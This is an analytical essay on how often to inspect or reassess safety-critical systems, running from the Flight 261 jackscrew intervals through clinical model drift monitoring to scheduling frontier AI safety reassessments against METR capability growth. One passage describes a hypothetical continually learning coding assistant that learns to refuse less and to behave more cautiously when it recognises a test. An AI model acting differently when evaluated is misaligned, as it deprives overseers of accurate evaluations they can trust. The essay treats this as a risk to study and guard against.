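Mechanics monitor the wear with an end-play check. They pull the stabilizer down with a restraining fixture and use a dial gauge to measure the end play, which is how far the screw moves inside the nut. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inch of end play. If it exceeds 0.040 inch, they must replace the assembly, which costs $80,000 according to Aviation Maintenance Magazine. A Boeing engineer testified that a nut at this limit could still bear ten times the greatest load it was designed for. The NTSB assumed that the threads on Flight 261 gave way at an end play of about 0.133 inch.

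### How the intervals grew

The table shows the airline's intervals in flight hours. Where the airline set a limit only in months, the hours are estimates based on how much its airplanes were flying at the time.

| From | Lubrication | End-play check |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400) |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months |
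| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550) | 30 months (about 9,550) |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

The NTSB could not establish what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for the extensions before 1996. That year, the FAA inspector responsible for the airline accepted the eight-month lubrication interval because the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had just raised its recommendation from 600–900 hours to 3,600 hours. The original design documents specified 300 to 350 hours.

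An industry committee chaired by an FAA official had produced the new figure. The chairman testified that reliability data supported it, but the committee had extended a package of maintenance tasks without analyzing each one. It had not considered the earlier recommendation, and nobody had consulted the design engineers.

Mechanics did the end-play check at every second "C check", a major scheduled inspection, so its interval also changed whenever the C-check interval did. In 1996, the airline asked the FAA to extend the C-check interval from 13 to 15 months and submitted the maintenance histories of five of its roughly 40 MD-80s. The FAA approved the request about a month later. Based on those histories, the airline had decided to keep two other lubrication tasks at shorter intervals, but nobody examined the end-play check separately.

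This extension from 26 to 30 months added 15% in calendar time, but the interval in flight hours grew by about half because the airplanes were also flying more. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first. Alaska was the only US airline to use the calendar limit alone, and its interval exceeded the 7,200-hour limit by about a third.

### A reading at the limit

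On September 27, 1997, a mechanic and an inspector in Oakland measured an end play of 0.040 inch, the maximum allowed, on the airplane that would later fly as Flight 261. The inspector wrote an instruction to replace the nut. He later told investigators that he had worried about leaving it for "another two years before you're going to check it again".

Three days later, when the airplane was due back in service, the lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the instruction because the reading was within the limit. He ordered a new check, which gave 0.033 inch in five measurements, and the airplane returned to service on October 2. The airline had no replacement in stock, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ordered one.

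The rules allowed this decision. But the difference between the two readings, 0.007 inch, equals the normal wear of 7,000 flight hours. The second team repeated the measurement five times and got consistent results, but a fault in the tool would have affected all five. The airline's only restraining fixture was homemade and did not meet Boeing's specifications. In tests, similar fixtures sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inch too low. The NTSB could not determine whether this had happened in 1997.

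After the crash, the NTSB analyzed 3,174 end-play measurements from 44 operators. Successive readings on the same airplanes should have agreed closely, but their correlations were only 0.55 and 0.42, and errors could reach 0.030 inch. An error of 0.007 inch hardly matters when the reading is 0.015 inch, but near the limit it can determine whether a worn part stays in service. In the NTSB's comparison, 70% of readings taken on the airplane were higher than more careful ones taken on a workbench, so most errors were on the safe side.

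The airline also had no trend to compare the reading with. Mechanics had checked the same jackscrew in 1993 and 1995, but the rules did not require them to record readings within the limit. If the end play was 0.007 inch when new, as the NTSB usually assumes, a reading of 0.040 inch after 17,699 flight hours meant the nut was wearing at nearly twice the normal rate. Even a reading of 0.033 inch meant about one and a half times normal.

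The manufacturer's overhaul manual called for a check every 1,000 hours if a jackscrew measured 0.034 to 0.039 inch on the workbench. The maintenance manual that airlines used had no such rule, so this airplane had the same 30-month interval between checks as one with a new nut.

### How the two extensions interacted

The delay time is the time end play takes to grow from 0.040 inch, when a check should lead to replacement, to 0.133 inch, when the threads fail. At the normal wear rate, this would take 93,000 flight hours, more than three times as long as the airplane had flown, so almost any inspection interval would have been safe.

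But the NTSB calculated that after September 1997 the nut wore at an average of 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, 12 times the normal rate. This cut the delay time to about 7,750 hours. A check every 7,200 hours would still have fallen within that time, but a check every 9,550 hours could miss it. The rule of inspecting at half the delay time would have given an interval of about 3,900 hours, close to the 3,600 that the manufacturer first recommended.

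The nut failed nearly 9,000 flight hours after its last check and about two months before the next one was due. Under the manufacturer's flight-hour limit, mechanics would have checked it 1,800 to 2,000 hours before the crash.

Investigators found no effective grease on the working threads, and dried residue filled the passage that should have carried grease into the nut. The last scheduled lubrication was four months before the crash. The mechanic responsible for it said the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated four and a half hours of work. The wear was too great to have developed in four months, so mechanics had probably missed or inadequately performed earlier lubrications too, but the NTSB could not determine how many.

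The longer lubrication interval left less room for such mistakes. The rest of Alaska's fleet showed that grease could last about 2,550 hours. Mechanics who lubricate every 500 hours can fail four times in a row before the grease is older than that, but at an interval of 2,550 hours a single failure leaves the grease in use for too long.

A simplified calculation shows how the lubrication and end-play check intervals combine. Suppose mechanics fail to lubricate the nut properly three times in a row after an end-play reading of 0.033 inch. The grease lasts 2,550 hours, and the nut then wears at 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours instead of 0.001. The table shows the end play at the next check.

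| Lubrication interval | Check after 5,000 hours | Check after 9,550 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 0.038 inch | 0.043 inch |
| 2,550 hours | 0.065 inch | 0.120 inch |

According to the NTSB, the threads begin to bend out of the way at about 0.093 inch. Extending only the check interval adds 0.005 inch of wear, and extending only the lubrication interval adds 0.027 inch. Extending both adds 0.082 inch, far more than the sum of the two. An analyst who assessed each change with the other interval unchanged would have found both acceptable. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* also attributes the crash to the combination of poor lubrication and long intervals between checks.

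### When a clean record justifies a longer interval

When Alaska Airlines extended the intervals in 1996, its record looked clean because it had never replaced a jackscrew on any of its MD-80s. It replaced its first three in 1999. After the crash, inspections found two more airplanes with badly worn nuts, so the nuts on three of its 34 MD-80s, including the one that crashed, had worn too fast. If 9% of a fleet has a problem, a random sample of five airplanes will include none of the affected ones 63% of the time.

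Even a larger sample of airplanes checked every 26 months could not have shown what happens if mechanics wait 30 months. Regular overhauls similarly prevent engineers from seeing how older parts fail. The NTSB concluded that a lack of recorded problems does not justify extending the interval for a critical task.

But airlines have extended many intervals safely. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a page of lessons from the accident, describes such changes as normal industry practice. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that US Airways lubricated its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, almost as rarely as Alaska, and had no reportable problems in 62 airplanes. With a 9% chance of a problem in each airplane, the chance of finding none would have been about 0.3%. Hawaiian Airlines lubricated every 1,000 hours and had problems in three of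 15 airplanes. On one of them, the NTSB traced the wear to abrasive grit from maintenance work. The interval therefore mattered less than how well mechanics did the work, though a long interval made poor work more dangerous.

Wear measurements are better evidence for extending an interval than an absence of failures. In a 1991 survey by McDonnell Douglas, operators of the DC-9, an earlier jet with a similar jackscrew, lubricated every 1,329 hours on average and reported wear of 0.0011 inch per 1,000 hours. MD-80 operators lubricated every 804 hours and reported wear of 0.0013 inch. These figures support an interval of about 1,300 hours but not one of 2,550, and an average can be low even when a few nuts are badly worn.

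Airlines can also extend intervals in small steps. Under its approved program, Alaska could lengthen some intervals by up to 10% without asking the FAA if it had data to justify the change. The lubrication interval went from 1,600 to 2,550 hours, an increase of 59%.

### What changed after the crash

Within two weeks of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to lubricate these jackscrews every 650 hours and check end play every 2,000. It later made them report the measurements. The NTSB doubted that 2,000 hours was short enough, because one contaminated nut at Hawaiian Airlines had worn at 0.015 inch per 1,000 hours. The FAA replied that mechanics would have extra chances to notice metal shavings at each lubrication, but a mechanic who skipped the lubrication would miss them.

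The NTSB made several recommendations to the FAA about maintenance intervals:

- The FAA should review the intervals for all critical parts and change any that airlines had extended without engineering evidence.
- Each interval should reflect the designers' assumptions and leave a margin for missed or badly done work.
- Airlines should supply data for each task they want to change, and obtain written agreement from both their FAA inspector and the FAA's certification engineers.
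- The end-play schedule should give mechanics at least two chances to find excessive wear before it becomes catastrophic.
- Airlines should keep every end-play measurement and calculate a wear rate for each airplane.

A later FAA notice, *N 8900.541*, limits short-term extensions to 10% of the interval or 500 hours, whichever is less. An airline must support them with technical analysis and may not use them to meet flight schedules or to lengthen the interval for a whole fleet.

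New rules did not guarantee that jackscrews were well lubricated. *FAA Investigates Safety Complaint Against Alaska Airlines* (Associated Press, 2005) reports that three of the airline's mechanics said they had found no grease on another MD-83's jackscrew. The airline then inspected all 26 of its remaining MD-80s. According to *Airliner Beset By More Grease Questions* (Lubes'n'Greases), 25 of the jackscrews had enough grease and one was dry in the middle.

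### Longer intervals for AI reassessments

An AI developer may also want to extend its reassessment interval after several clean results, and Anthropic has moved from three months to six. As with the jackscrew, a few clean results are weak evidence that a longer interval is safe. If a safety argument became false once a year on average, and every reassessment detected this, the developer would still have a 37% chance of passing four quarterly reassessments in a row.

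How often a model needs reassessment also depends on the upkeep done in between, such as updating misuse filters, investigating alarms and blocking new jailbreaks. If a developer cuts back this work in the same year that it doubles the reassessment interval, it should assess the two changes together. It should also consider how heavily people use the model, since six months with ten times as many users gives attackers many more chances to find a weakness.

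Developers could get better evidence by measuring how quickly safeguards weaken. A developer could leave the filters on a low-risk model unchanged for six months and test them every month against newly published jailbreaks. If the filters still blocked nearly all the jailbreaks at the end, the developer would have some evidence for a longer interval on similar models. A steady fall in the blocking rate would be a reason to keep the shorter interval, even if no attack had yet caused harm.

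## Machine-learning models in service: scheduled updates against drift alarms

Hospitals use machine-learning models to predict outcomes such as whether a patient will die after an operation. Developers train such a model on past patients and don't change it once it is in use, but its predictions can get worse because patients and treatments change. Hospitals record what happens to their patients, so researchers can measure this decline over many years, which nobody can yet do for the safety of frontier AI.

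EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, has one of the longest records. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that every prediction model has an expiration date, though usually nobody states it.

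### Changes in the patients and changes in the risk

Covariate drift is a change in a model's inputs, and concept drift is a change in the relation between those inputs and the outcome. EuroSCORE had both. The model never changed, so its average prediction rose only because surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors. Deaths still fell, so patients with the same risk factors must have become less likely to die, probably because care improved.

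EuroSCORE's discrimination, its ability to give higher risks to the patients who go on to die, showed no steady decline. But its calibration, the match between predicted and actual death rates, failed. Poor calibration is often easy to correct, because analysts can adjust the predictions, for instance by scaling them all down, without retraining the model.

Inputs alone are an unreliable guide to performance. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, warns that neither changed nor stable inputs prove whether a model's predictions have become worse. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used data from seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts deaths within two weeks. Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, which caused no detectable shift in the data. At another, changes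 in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests did cause shifts, and the model became worse at identifying which patients with respiratory disease would die.

### Ten schedules at a children's hospital

How often a model needs retraining depends on how fast its performance declines. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records of 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. Their model estimates each child's chance of admission on arrival, and these chances are added up to forecast the beds needed that day. They trained the model on the first year of data and simulated the next five years under ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none.

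| Retraining | Average error in the daily forecast, in beds |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The hospital admitted about 38 children a day. Without retraining, the average error rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, while discrimination fell only from 0.85 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decline was uneven, with the data changing little until January 2022 and then sharply as COVID-19 spread through Western Australia. This sudden change may explain why retraining every three months did slightly worse than retraining every six, since the result depends partly on how soon after the change the next retraining falls.

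Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly. The table supports this, although their tests failed to detect a difference between weekly and monthly retraining, which does not prove there is none. Each extra retraining removes about 29 bed-days of forecasting error when moving from half-yearly to monthly, but fewer than two when moving from monthly to weekly. Each retraining took about five minutes on four powerful processors, so computing time hardly matters, but the researchers did not count the staff time needed to check a new version before using it.

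The right interval varies even between hospitals in the same city. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) covers 589,310 visits to another Perth hospital, which treats adults and children. Retraining cut the average error from 7.4 beds to between 4 and 4.5, and quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly. Even with scheduled retraining, the error grew over the six years. Each retraining used all earlier data, so the newest patients were a small part of the training data.

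### Updating when an alarm goes off

The alternative to scheduled updates is to monitor the model and update it only when something seems to have changed. A common drift detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results. When the newer part of the window differs from the older part by more than chance would explain, ADWIN raises an alarm and discards the older results.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested drift alarms on data from 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained three models on data from 2013 and, over the next ten years, recalibrated each one whenever the drift detector ADWIN found that its calibration had worsened. The model for deaths needed two recalibrations, the one for pneumonia four, and the one for unplanned returns to hospital six. A quarterly schedule would have required about 40 for each. All three models needed their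 first recalibration in 2014, so a first check after several years would have come far too late.

The recalibrations kept predicted rates close to actual ones, but they restored accuracy only for the model that predicted returns to hospital. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration improved it for both groups without closing the gap. The detector monitored all patients together, so it was not designed to find such a gap.

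Monitoring each group separately would produce more false alarms. A detector that runs once a week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A hospital that ran 20 such detectors could expect about ten a year. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay real ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a trade-off among false alarms, delay, the number of outcomes the hospital must collect, and how finely it divides its patients.

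The wrong time window can also hide a real change. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the COVID-19 period as a whole with earlier data. With a 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

### When a schedule beats an alarm

Direct comparisons of the two approaches disagree. In Toronto, updating the model after a drift alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals of seven to 60 days. But Subasri and colleagues appear to have tuned the alarm's settings on the same period they used for the comparison, which would favor the alarm. They also report that alarm-triggered updating raised discrimination by 0.44 over a model that was never updated. That gain is implausibly large, because the model without updates would have had to be little better than chance, or worse.

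*When to Retrain* (2026) found that retraining on a fixed schedule mostly worked better than drift alarms on artificial data. After an abrupt change, models retrained on a schedule were 70% accurate, compared with about 62% for two kinds of alarm. After a gradual change, scheduled retraining reached 71% and the ADWIN alarm 55%. Alarms did slightly better when old patterns kept returning, but that difference could have been due to chance. Scheduled retraining also did better on loan records. Unlike retraining triggered by an alarm, it doesn't have to wait for evidence of a change.

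Whether drift alarms or scheduled updates are cheaper depends largely on the cost of each update. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a monitored system cost more than periodic retraining under two of three kinds of drift. Once retraining carried a real cost, those two differences were no longer detectable, and the monitored system was cheaper under the third kind. It was also cheaper on stable data, where it never retrained and the scheduled system retrained three times.

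The results also depend on the choice of drift detector. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) reports that one detector never raised an alarm on data from Alibaba, so the model did no better than a model that was never retrained. On data from Google, two other detectors raised alarms so often that they used more energy than periodic retraining. For each of the three datasets, at least one detector saved energy without losing performance, but an operator would have to know in advance which one to use.

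Unnecessary updates, like unnecessary overhauls, can do harm. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patients whose risk stayed constant, and every updating method left the model worse calibrated than no updating. With few recent outcomes to learn from, an update can fit the model to chance variation rather than a real change. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that when recent outcomes were scarce, adjusting the overall level of risk was more reliable than refitting the whole model.

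Combining scheduled updates with drift alarms limits both dangers. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a model that screens for drug-resistant bacteria. The plan is to retrain it every six months, and immediately if any of four performance measures falls below its target. The new version replaces the old one only if it does at least as well on recent data it has not seen.

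Scheduled retraining works well for the Perth model because retraining is cheap and rarely makes the model much worse, so nobody needs to find a fault to justify it. Retraining a frontier model costs far more and may change its behavior in ways that need a new safety assessment. The case for scheduled retraining is therefore weaker for frontier models. There is a better case for checking them on fixed dates, since a check does not change the model.

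### A model of when to retrain

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) put a price on keeping an old model, which it called the staleness cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, set out a more general version. Time consists of T periods, and at the start of each one the operator either retrains the model at a cost c or keeps it. The model makes N predictions per period, and each mistake costs e. Measured in units of eN, the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, the total is

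total cost = a × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all T periods), where a = c/(eN)

If a is 0.1, retraining costs as much as getting a tenth of one period's predictions wrong.

Suppose that training on data one period newer lowers the error rate by at most q. Replacing a model that is g periods old then lowers it by at most gq, and the benefit lasts for the h periods until the next retraining. Retraining can be worthwhile only if ghq is at least a. If the intervals are equal, g and h are the same, so the interval must be at least √(a/q), which has the same form as the square-root rule for shutdown valves. Regol and colleagues prove that, whether or not the intervals are equal, the best number of retrainings is at most T − √(a/q). With eight periods, a at 0.9 and q at 0.05, the limit is three retrainings.

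To choose the dates, they use an algorithm called UPF:

1. Test each past model on the data from every later period.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from its training date, the test date, the gap between them and a measure of how the data have shifted. Attach a range of uncertainty to each prediction.
3. Forecast the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. For each option, take the cost that has only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and retrain if that figure is lower for retraining.
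4. Add the results from the new period and repeat.

The table shows average results for a model that predicts whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. The last row shows results for the best possible schedule, which requires knowing the future.

| Method | Retrainings when cheap (a = 0.1) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive (a = 0.9) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
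| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The alarm led to an average of one retraining at either price, because drift detection does not depend on price. UPF had the lowest cost across a range of prices on six of seven datasets. Its lead over the next best method was below 1% on three of those six, and was largest, at 18%, in identifying animals in wildlife photographs.

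UPF extends past trends, so it could not have predicted a break like the one in Perth in January 2022. It also schedules only the repair, assuming that the operator learns the model's error rate each period at no extra cost, whereas inspecting a frontier safety argument is expensive.

### Outcomes that arrive late

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that learning whether a prediction was right takes several days for much credit card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for medical outcomes. If a company checks its model every month but outcomes arrive 120 days late, a sudden decline goes undetected for about 135 days on average. Weekly checks would reduce this only to about 124 days.

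*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how a delay in learning outcomes can keep an alarm from going off. It simulates a model that predicts whether people will seek mental health treatment, with an alarm that goes off when the model's precision, the share of positive predictions that prove correct, falls by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for this use, it never went off during the simulation.

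Companies therefore also estimate performance without outcomes. One common method uses the model's confidence in its predictions. If the model is 90% confident in each of 100 predictions, the method estimates that 90 are correct. This works while the confidence is accurate. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the model may stay 90% confident but be right only 70% of the time, so the estimate will be too high when a warning is most needed.

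Acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it. If a model warns that a patient is deteriorating and doctors save the patient, the record looks the same as a false alarm. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that leaving some patients untreated for comparison could show whether the model's warnings are accurate but may be unethical. AI developers have a similar problem when they ban a user who seems to be planning an attack, since they may never learn whether the attack would have happened.

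### Monitoring the assumptions of a safety case

A drift detector monitors data or performance, but a safety case also depends on claims about many other things. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires developers to monitor such claims with safety performance indicators, or SPIs. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each SPI belongs to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

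Suppose a safety case claims that a car sees pedestrians early enough to brake gently. An SPI could count emergency stops for pedestrians per 10,000 miles, with a limit of two. A third stop would show the claim is false before the car has hit anyone. Engineers call the count of emergency stops a leading indicator and a count of collisions a lagging one. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. When an SPI crosses its threshold, the developer may have to lower the cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas, update the software or ground the fleet.

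SPIs that are all within their limits do not prove that the safety case holds. An SPI can miss a false claim, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back in time. A full safety case also has too many claims for each to have an SPI.

Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the SPIs themselves are working. They would alert the developer if, for example:

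- an accident happens although no SPI lower in the safety case gave a warning;
- an SPI crosses its threshold again before engineers have finished investigating the last time;
- engineers cannot find out why an SPI crossed its threshold;
- an SPI keeps crossing its threshold after a fix.

The proposal is untested and presents its list as incomplete. The first alert comes only after an accident, which is too late if one accident could be catastrophic. The second could be useful sooner. An AI developer that receives new jailbreak reports faster than it can investigate the old ones has reason to doubt its safeguards before any serious harm occurs. More frequent reassessments would then only add to the backlog.

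### When the model keeps learning

So far, models have stayed fixed between updates, which let developers test a version and know that users would get the same one. Continual learning removes this certainty because the model's weights change as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes continual learning from storing notes about a user or looking up documents, neither of which changes a chatbot's weights. Nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights the way a developer can delete a harmful document.

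The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have legitimate reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. After six months, the test report no longer describes the model accurately, although nobody has released a new version or attacked the model.

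An update can also overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Subasri and colleagues encountered it in Toronto when they trained their model for longer at each update. Updating a chatbot could overwrite its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

A model that changes a little with every conversation has no new release to trigger a reassessment. The Oxford Martin essay suggests reassessing such a model automatically once it has moved more than a set amount from the version that evaluators tested. This limit would work like the repair limit on a railway. The essay also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that learn from those that control safety. It acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed, and in January 2026 it described large-scale continual learning in frontier models as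 still some way off.

As with capability scores, the measurement behind such a limit must change when the danger does. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model goes from refusing all such requests to answering all of them, while treating every other request as before. Its behavior has changed in only 0.01% of cases, so a 1% limit on overall change would not trigger a reassessment. The developer would have to test dangerous requests separately and keep those tests out of the model's training data.

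## METR's capability measurements: intervals when the hazard keeps growing

The square-root rule for shutdown valves assumes that a hidden failure will be as likely and as harmful next year as it is today. Frontier AI models change too quickly for this assumption to be safe. METR tracks the change by measuring each model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. The time horizon of frontier models has been doubling every few months. If the danger from a false safety argument grows at a similar rate, a reassessment interval that is right today will soon be too long.

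### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent works for two hours. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

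The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt each one, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to the probability p that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). If a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At 80% success, the horizon on the same curve is 26 minutes. METR (2026) warns that two parameters are too few to fit both ends of the curve separately, so a model that improves on the hardest tasks can appear to have a shorter 80% horizon.

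A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised task suite METR adopted in 2026, puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

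In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

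### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

The full title of the November update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because METR has been running out of difficult tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, a handful of long ones determine where its curve crosses 50%. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using in May 2026.

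Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the ends of that range are 13 months of progress apart. A developer that scheduled its reassessments using such an estimate could unknowingly be a year late.

The statistical method also matters more near the top of the scale. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

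Longer tasks take more work to prepare. If four experts each attempt a month-long task, timing it takes four months of work, and some of the experts may fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR already relied on an expert's estimate of the completion time for 29% of its 228 tasks, because it had no valid human times for them.

Evaluating a new model takes at least one to two weeks. The runs should take only about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need fixing, and reviewers have to check runs in which the agent may have cheated. In May 2026, METR listed three recent models for which it had no time horizon estimate, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

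METR is also trying measures that don't require a human completion time for every task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. The method compares two models directly, but has so far been tried on only one task.

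In inspection-model terms, the cost of an inspection is rising, its detection probability may be falling, and the hazard may be growing at the same time.

### Inspecting against a rising hazard

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan's 1963 model does not need a constant hazard rate. Let F(t) be the probability that a safety argument has become false by time t, and f(t) the rate at which that probability grows. Reassessments take place at times x₁, x₂ and so on. As before, each reassessment costs c, and a hidden failure causes losses at rate d.

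Suppose the developer moves reassessment k slightly later. Any failure since the previous reassessment, which has probability F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁), stays hidden a little longer. But the later date also catches failures that would otherwise have occurred just after it. Each of these would have stayed hidden until xₖ₊₁, so catching it saves d(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) plus the cost of one more reassessment. At the best date, the two effects balance:

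d(F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁)) = f(xₖ)(d(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + c)

Rearranging gives a recurrence, in which each interval follows from the one before:

xₖ₊₁ − xₖ = (F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁))/f(xₖ) − c/d

The developer still has to find the first date by trial and error. If the hazard rises steadily, a first date set too early eventually produces a negative interval, and one set too late eventually makes the intervals lengthen.

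In 1974, the mathematician Joseph Keller published a simpler approximation, which replaces separate dates with a frequency of checks, n(t). If the hazard rate is h(t), checks cost cn(t) per unit of time. Failures stay hidden for 1/(2n(t)) on average, so they cost dh(t)/(2n(t)). The sum is lowest when

n(t) = √(h(t)d/(2c))

The best frequency is therefore proportional to the square root of hazard times loss. With a constant hazard, this is the shutdown-valve rule.

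The table shows the results of both methods for the earlier invented example, in which a reassessment costs $2 million, a false argument costs $40 million a year, and the hazard rate starts at 0.5 a year. The hazard now doubles every 3.6 months. The approximation uses the hazard at the start of each interval.

| Interval | Recurrence, months | Approximation, months |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.4 |
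| Second | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Third | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The approximation makes the first interval three weeks too long because it leaves out how much the hazard grows before the first reassessment. Later intervals are also about 15% too long. Errors of that size add only about 1% to the total cost, so the approximation is good enough for rough planning.

### From 5.4 months to 1.7

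Hazard and loss enter Keller's formula only as a product, so growth in the loss has the same effect as growth in the hazard. If the loss per unit of unnoticed time doubled every 3.6 months because a more capable model can do more harm, it would grow about tenfold in a year. The best interval would shrink by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from 5.4 months to 1.7. The yearly cost of the best schedule would rise from $8.9 million to about $28 million.

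This example assumes that loss is proportional to time horizon, which nobody has shown. Equal multiples of the horizon do not even represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length rises from two minutes to 30. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

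The interval after a year would be 3.0 months if loss grew with the square root of the time horizon, and 16 days if it grew with the square. Loss might also grow in jumps, changing little until a model can complete every step of an attack and then rising sharply.

METR's trend describes successive models, since a released model's weights normally stay the same. The example therefore fits a developer that keeps replacing its flagship model, and the changes come in steps. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. The estimate more than doubled in that one release.

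If the cost of an assessment also grew tenfold in a year, the formula would keep the interval at 5.4 months, although the expected harm would be ten times as high. The rule would correctly balance the cost of assessments against the expected harm, but it would not stop the harm from growing. A developer would then need cheaper tests more than a better schedule.

### When the interval is shorter than the assessment

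If the product of hazard and loss doubles every 3.6 months, the best interval between assessments halves every 7.2 months, so it eventually becomes shorter than the time an assessment takes.

| Length of the assessment | Time until the best interval is shorter |
|---|---|
| 3 months, as in a long audit | 6 months |
| 1 month | 17 months |
| 3 weeks, as in METR's visit to Anthropic | 21 months |
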